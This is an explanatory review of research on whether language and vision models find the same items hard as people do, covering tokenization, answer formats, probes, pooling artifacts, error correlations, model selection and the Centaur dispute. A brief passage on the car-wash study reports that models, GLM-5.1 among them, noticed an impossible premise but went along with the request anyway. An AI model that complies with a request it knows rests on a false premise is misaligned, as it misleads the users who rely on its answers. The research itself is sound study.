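Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) changed how text was split into tokens without changing the text itself. Grouping digits from the right raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%, and splitting words into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. On most other tasks, unusual tokens did little harm to a strong model. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance when the text was split at random, while a weaker model kept 73.1%.

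Tokenization therefore explains specific difficulty well on items about digits and letters, but poorly on most other items. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on texts in which no word is split into several tokens. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, so the models may have done worse on the other texts because the words were rare, not because they were split.

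### Different read-out

A system can have the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, showed models 200 photographs and asked which of nine locations contained a named object. Qwen3-VL-4B was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in English and 20.0% when the same nine locations were given as pixel coordinates, where guessing would give 11.1%. Two models that tied with English options differed by 39 points in one coordinate system and by 54 points in another, with a different model ahead each time. Equal accuracy in one answer format is therefore weak evidence of equal accuracy in another, even with the same pictures.

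Researchers can look for unused evidence with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. In *Sophon* (2026), probes recovered spatial directions from several vision encoders with 83–85% accuracy, though the complete models often failed to report them. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) likewise found that information about the slant of textured surfaces reached the language part of the model, but the answers clustered around a few values.

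Prior knowledge can override what a model has seen. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that the correct count differed from the familiar one. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar count, a probe had favoured the correct count at an intermediate layer in 62.5% of cases. This is good evidence that those errors didn't come from misreading the picture, although a probe may find information that the model itself couldn't have used.

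Models fail in similar ways on text questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Models often recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The researchers wrote 1,145 related requests that hide an impossible premise among irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of these requests. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway in 44.0% of them. The models often knew the relevant facts when asked about them without the misleading task. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday questions.

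### Different time and computation

People can take longer over a hard item, while a model may process every picture in much the same way. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), Budny and colleagues tested whether this explains some differences between people and vision–language models. People and four models, including GPT-4o, did three kinds of task: finding the odd one out among six geometric figures, counting up to eight shapes, and deciding whether a rotated letter was mirrored.

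Models were less accurate on the problems that took people longer. Across 37 geometric concepts, model accuracy correlated at −0.73 with human response time and at 0.75 with human accuracy. Across rotation angles, its correlation with human response time was −0.88. When shapes overlapped, people took longer to count them and were slightly less accurate, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Comparing accuracies alone can therefore understate shared difficulty, because a person may still answer a hard item correctly by taking longer, while a model gets it wrong.

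Giving each overlapping shape its own colour clearly helped the models but had no significant effect on people's speed or accuracy. Budny and colleagues think colours let a model refer to each shape in words and count the shapes one by one.

Giving models more steps tests whether their errors come from a lack of step-by-step processing. Models trained to reason in text reached 99.7% accuracy when the shapes were separate and differently coloured, but did not improve significantly when shapes overlapped. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate images, became nearly perfect at mental rotation and counted separate shapes without error, but found overlapping shapes no easier. Extra computation removed errors only on items that the models could break into steps. A lack of step-by-step processing is therefore a convincing explanation for those errors, but a more speculative one for errors on overlapping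 shapes.

### Lapses, irrelevant text and response bias

Lapses of attention are noise as long as they are equally likely on every item. In the earlier test of easy and hard items, if two people each lapse on 10% of trials and get those wrong, the correlation between their single responses falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Their true item accuracies still correlate perfectly, because lapses lower all of them by the same proportion. But Alvarez and Konkle warn that attention may vary with difficulty. Lapses that occur more often on certain items help make those items hard.

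The effect of irrelevant text on a model can be noise or specific difficulty, depending on the experiment. *The Illusion of Robustness* placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question in the benchmark MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points overall, but on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by 26.2 points after adjusting for chance variation. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that GPT-5.4 was already unsure about, but nothing the researchers tested predicted whether a question would become easier or harder.

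If the same irrelevant text precedes a question on every run, its effect looks like a stable property of that question. Using a different text each time averages out some of the effect. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37, so they depended partly on the question and partly on the text.

This sensitivity is unlikely to explain very weak agreement with people. The published figures suggest that the changes in GPT-5.4's accuracy had a standard deviation of very roughly 10 points, compared with perhaps 35 for its accuracy across questions. Unrelated changes of that size would lower a correlation with people by only about 4%.

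Response bias can raise or lower agreement. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, both observers were biased towards "dog", which produced a kappa of 0.14. If one had been biased towards "cat" instead, kappa would have been −0.14, and neither observer's accuracy would have changed.

Some apparent response biases are part of perception. In Kim and Burge's study of sloping surfaces, people chose horizontal and vertical directions too often. They did not do this with artificial surfaces matched for direction, slant, distance and contrast, even though they used the same controls to answer. The preference therefore came from how they interpreted unclear images, not from a habit in using the controls. The model shared this preference because it had learned from natural scenes, not because Kim and Burge had fitted it to the participants.

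### How pooling misleads

Researchers can miss any of these causes when they pool items from different conditions. The table shows percent accuracy for people and two hypothetical models on twelve pictures, four in each condition. People and both models average 60%.

| Condition | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90, 90, 70, 70 | 90, 70, 90, 70 | 50, 50, 30, 30 |
| Line drawings | 70, 70, 50, 50 | 70, 50, 70, 50 | 70, 70, 50, 50 |
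| Silhouettes | 50, 50, 30, 30 | 50, 30, 50, 30 | 90, 90, 70, 70 |

Model A's average accuracy in each of the three conditions matches people's exactly, so the correlation across condition averages is 1. Within each condition, the correlation between its accuracies on individual pictures and people's is 0. Across all twelve pictures, the correlation is 0.73, entirely because of the differences between conditions.

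Model B shows the reverse pattern. Within each condition (photographs, drawings and silhouettes), it finds the same pictures hard as people do, with a correlation of 1. But it is best at silhouettes and worst at photographs, so the correlation between conditions is −1. Across all twelve pictures, the correlation is −0.45.

Studies often report correlations between conditions. *HUME* (2025), for example, reports a rank correlation of 0.52 between people and language models across 19 combinations of task and language, and interprets it as partly shared difficulty. That interpretation is reasonable for whole tasks, but within a task the models could resemble either A or B. Budny and colleagues' correlation of 0.75 across geometric concepts has the same limitation.

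Differences in difficulty within a single benchmark have a similar effect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) analysed the results of 72 language models on 14,042 exam questions. The models' errors were strongly correlated when the analysis treated all questions as equally hard. Once it allowed difficulty to vary, the correlations became much weaker, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. This adjustment makes sense for testing whether two models share errors that other models don't make, but it would be a mistake in a study of whether models and people find the same questions hard, because it would remove the shared difficulty the study is meant to measure.

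### Finding the cause

A researcher who finds a weak correlation between a model and people can narrow down the cause with six tests. The first five often need only existing data, while the last usually needs a new experiment.

1. Correct for reliability. Alvarez and Konkle recommend collecting at least two responses to each item, which is the minimum for estimating noise. If the corrected correlation is high, the systems find much the same items hard and there is little left to explain.

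2. Match accuracy within each condition, for example by choosing a model or a viewing time that gives equal scores. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), better prompts raised the accuracy of four models on 18 problems but lowered the correlation with people for three of them. The models may have become less like people, or they may just have made too few errors for a useful comparison.

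3. Correlate item accuracies within each condition. If the correlation is high between conditions but near zero within them, as with model A, the systems share only the difficulty that the experimenters created by varying the conditions. Model B's pattern suggests that something about whole conditions, such as a reliance on texture, affects one system more than the other.

4. Compare the wrong answers. Shared wrong answers suggest a shared cue or bias, while scattered ones are more likely to be guesses. Some errors point directly to a cause. On sums with an extra digit in the answer, Singh and Strouse found that when GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer of the right length, its first three digits were always correct and its fourth always wrong. The fourth digit is where the second token begins, and a person would have no reason to fail at that point.

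5. Regress each system's errors on properties of the items, which means estimating how much each property matters when the others stay the same. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting letters depended more on the length of the word and the number of letters to count than on tokens. Those properties could plausibly make counting harder for people too. Errors about a letter's position increased with the length of the token that contained it, which a person never sees. In Kim and Burge's data, by contrast, the same properties mattered for people and the model: both made larger errors on surfaces that were more distant, less slanted or bumpier. Properties that vary together can mislead such an analysis. Bumpy surfaces were more common at oblique angles, so Kim and Burge checked the effect separately for oblique and for horizontal or vertical directions.

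6. Alter one factor and see whether agreement changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) did this by rewording moral scenarios that people and models had rated similarly. People's ratings of the new versions correlated at only 0.54 with their ratings of the originals, while those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less. Agreement between people and models was considerably weaker on the new versions, so the original wording had hidden a difference in what they responded to. If the alteration also changes accuracy, as training on shape did, the researcher has to match accuracy again before attributing the change in agreement to that factor.

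## Does a strong correlation show that a model works as people do?

A model can fail on the same items as people even if it works differently. Geirhos and colleagues argue that systems with the same strategy must make similar errors, but that similar errors don't establish a shared strategy. They use "strategy" to mean an algorithm, the series of steps that leads from an input to an answer.

Their example is a pair of programs that sort lists of numbers. Quicksort picks one number, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, then repeats this within each part. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. The two programs take different steps but produce the same sorted lists. If both use a faulty rule that compares numbers alphabetically, so that 10 comes before 9, they will get exactly the same lists wrong, and kappa between them will be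 1. We can't tell them apart from a record of right and wrong answers, but we might from their timing, because simple versions of Quicksort become very slow on lists that are already sorted.

In places the paper treats any kappa above zero as a sign of similar strategies, which its own argument doesn't support. Even the more careful claim needs qualifying, because some systems with the same strategy make different errors.

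### Where shared errors can come from

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a correlation implies at least an indirect causal link through other variables. When models and people fail on the same items, the items themselves may be that link. In an earlier example, 20 wrong answer keys raised kappa from 0 to 0.47. Twenty pictures too dark for anyone to recognise would have the same effect, as would 20 ambiguous questions on which nobody chose the listed answer.

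Comparing the model with a human baseline does not solve this problem. If people agree with each other only because they all fail on the dark pictures, any model that also fails on dark pictures can match the human level of agreement. A crude program that nobody believes works like a person is a useful second baseline. If this program agrees with people about as well as the model does, the model's agreement is weak evidence about how it works.

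A model can also agree with people because of how it was trained, even if it works differently. Golan and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On similar photographs, this network would mostly give the same answers as people. A less accurate network that ignored these traces could work more like people do. Training a model directly on human responses further increases the risk of misleading agreement. Agreement is more informative when a model has had no such training, as with the multi-view network VGGT, but it can still arise because some items are hard for any observer.

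### When similar systems make different errors

The claim that a shared strategy requires shared errors holds only if we account for noise. As an earlier section showed, an observer and its perfect duplicate have an expected kappa of 0 if every item is equally hard.

It also requires comparable test conditions. Suppose a person recognises 80% of pictures at a glance and 98% with unlimited time. Kappa between the two sets of results can't exceed 0.15, even though both come from the same person with the same knowledge of objects.

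In a 2020 article on comparing people and machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Poor eyesight, a short viewing time or an awkward answer format can lower performance without changing competence. Firestone therefore recommended putting similar limits on people and machines, for example by restricting people to the answers available to the machine.

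Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They warn against overlooking factors that hold back a competent model's performance. They also warn against dismissing a model's strategy because it isn't the human one, since a model can be competent at a task without doing it as people do.

Researchers could use the distinction to excuse any failure, so a claim that some limit caused the errors needs a test. The claim is plausible if the errors disappear when researchers remove the limit. In the counting experiments by Budny and colleagues, the errors disappeared when models could reason step by step, but only for shapes that did not overlap.

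Whether two systems that share a strategy must also share errors depends on what counts as a strategy. Two birdwatchers may both identify birds by comparing them with birds they remember. If they have seen different species, they will make different mistakes even though they follow the same steps. Different errors can therefore reflect different knowledge rather than a different algorithm.

### Can the best-fitting model be the wrong one?

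Researchers often compare many models and conclude that the one that best predicts people's behavior is most like them. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this reasoning on simulated participants, for whom they knew which model was the right choice.

The odd-one-out task used three photographs of objects. A vision network represents each photograph as a list of numbers, from which researchers can calculate how similar two photographs are. The predicted odd one out is the photograph outside the most similar pair. To improve the predictions, researchers often reweight and mix the numbers using a matrix fitted to human choices. For a network with 1,000 numbers per photograph, the matrix has a million entries.

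The simulation had four steps:

1. Fit each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgments.
2. Adjust the randomness of each network's choices to match people's. The majority choice of the other participants predicts a person's choice only 67.8% of the time.
3. Use one of the networks to generate a set of simulated human responses.
4. Fit all 20 networks to these responses from scratch, and find out which one best predicts responses that were not used for fitting.

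A perfect method would always pick the network that generated the responses. This one picked it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand simulated trials, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time.

The mistakes were systematic. A version of CLIP often won on responses that another network had generated. Giving all the networks the same number of adjustable values did not help. In a larger set of 30 networks, the winner had the right type of training (with labels, without labels, or with images and text) only 73.7% of the time.

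This is partly because fitting moved all the networks' representations towards a similar, more human-like pattern. Networks that had to change a lot to fit people were harder to identify afterwards. Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but made predictions of human choices less accurate. With the most flexible fitting, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real human data, and none was significantly better than all the others.

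The exact percentages apply only to this task and these networks. Real comparisons are harder in one respect, because the simulation always included the right model among the candidates, while no candidate in a real study is a human brain. However, the problem comes from flexible fitting, so it does not carry over directly to kappas between people and classifiers not fitted to human responses.

### Do equally good predictors use the same information?

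Re Depaolini and Hasson, whose six networks predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people, also used three methods to make heat maps of the parts of an image each prediction depended on. Grad-CAM traces the influence of features inside the network, while LIME and pixel masking cover parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes.

DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins predicted the ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. The other four networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.56. Copies of the same network produced similar heat maps, with average correlations of 0.76 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and LIME. Heat maps from different networks agreed much less. Their agreement was moderate at best with Grad-CAM, low with LIME and near zero with pixel masking, except between two closely related VGG networks.

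The near-zero result is the least convincing. Pixel masking took too long to repeat on every copy of a network, so its reliability is unknown and noise could explain the low correlations. Noise is a less likely explanation for LIME, because its maps were similar across copies. But all copies shared the same fixed image-processing layers, which account for some of that similarity.

A second analysis used the participants' ratings of image quality instead of heat maps. These ratings correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by measuring quality. When Re Depaolini and Hasson adjusted for quality, the correlation with authenticity fell to 0.01 and 0.03 for the two VGG networks, and to between 0.15 and 0.24 for the others. EfficientNetB3 had the lowest correlation before the adjustment, at 0.50, but its correlation afterward was 0.20.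 A ranking by unadjusted correlation would put both VGG networks ahead of it, although they captured almost nothing specific to authenticity.

### The dispute over Centaur

The best-known dispute about prediction and explanation concerns Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Many of these choices have no right answer. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a written record of the session so far.

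The measure was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Lower values are better. On participants outside the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new story and a study of logical reasoning.

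Critics suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) reported that Centaur outperformed the specialised models on some tasks even without any information about the task. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than the specialised models when it had no record of earlier choices.

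In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both when the instructions were removed and when they were replaced. With only the earlier choices, it beat them on two. However, it always did significantly better with the original text.

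Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The tests without the proper instructions are weak evidence for this. The remaining text still described what participants saw and how many points they won, which is often enough to infer the task. The participants also never received the instruction to output J, so a model trained to predict their choices would be expected to ignore it. The test with only the earlier choices is stronger evidence, because it shows that Centaur can predict some behaviour without any information about the task. But people's earlier choices do help predict their later ones, and a model that uses these patterns could also use information about the task.

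Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation more widely, using 14 smaller models they had trained on the same data. Some of these matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice with placeholders, but kept the choices and the general form of the text. Across about 30 experiments, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. Choice history alone therefore can't explain how well these models predict people. The 75.7% may overstate how much the models normally rely on those details, though, because text full of placeholders is unlike their training data and could itself have misled them.

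Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's findings before publication. In the same article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, argues that the critics tested too few tasks to refute the wider programme but did enough "to shift the burden of proof".

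A model that uses the details of a task may still not use them as people do. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". Oh and Gobet also do not regard such models as theories, since the models don't explain how a person arrives at a choice. They suggest using the models only to estimate how predictable people's choices are, and only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. The scores of their eight main models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03 on 18 new experiments, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on familiar ones.

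### Items on which models disagree

Ordinary test items often separate models poorly because several models give the same answers as people. One remedy is to choose or create items on which the models disagree. Golan and colleagues call these controversial stimuli.

Suppose we want an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. A program starts with random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the smallest of four numbers:

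- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

Suppose model A gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 3, while model B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7. The score is 0.8, above the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. People who then judge the image can't agree with both models, so at least one model must be wrong about what people see.

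When two standard classifiers disagreed in this way, people usually saw no digit at all, which counts against both models. The classifiers were nearly perfect on normal handwritten digits. Over the whole set of images, the model that best predicted people's responses learns what images of each digit look like, not just how to tell digits apart. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small pictures of objects, the best model combined both kinds of learning. The best model in each experiment fell short of the noise ceiling. On normal digits alone, the standard classifiers predicted people's responses better than the best model from the first experiment did.

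In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter. They compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models assigned to the sentences. On randomly chosen pairs, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Even a simple table of how often one word follows another did quite well.

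The models differed clearly on sentence pairs chosen to make two models disagree. GPT-2 and RoBERTa did best on these pairs, and the word table did worst. Even GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as much more likely than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", but all ten people who saw this pair chose the sentence about rust. All nine models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the fact that the differences were not clear on random sentences.

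Scores on controversial items are only relative. If two models prefer different sentences in every pair, each human choice agrees with exactly one of them, so their scores must add up to 100%. A score of 30% means that the other model did better, not that the model predicts people worse than chance in general. The method also can't find mistakes that all the candidates share, because it selects only items on which they disagree. When both sentences in an artificial pair are odd, people may also judge them differently from normal language.

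Creating an image for every combination becomes impractical as the number of models and categories grows. Nine digit models form 36 pairs, and each pair needs 90 images to cover every combination of two digits, for a total of 3,240. Twenty models and 1,000 categories would require about 190 million images, so researchers would have to use a sample.

The method also does not explain why one model predicts people's responses better than another. GPT-2 predicted them best across all the sentence pairs, but it differed from the other models in its training text, training task and often its architecture, and any of these could be the reason.
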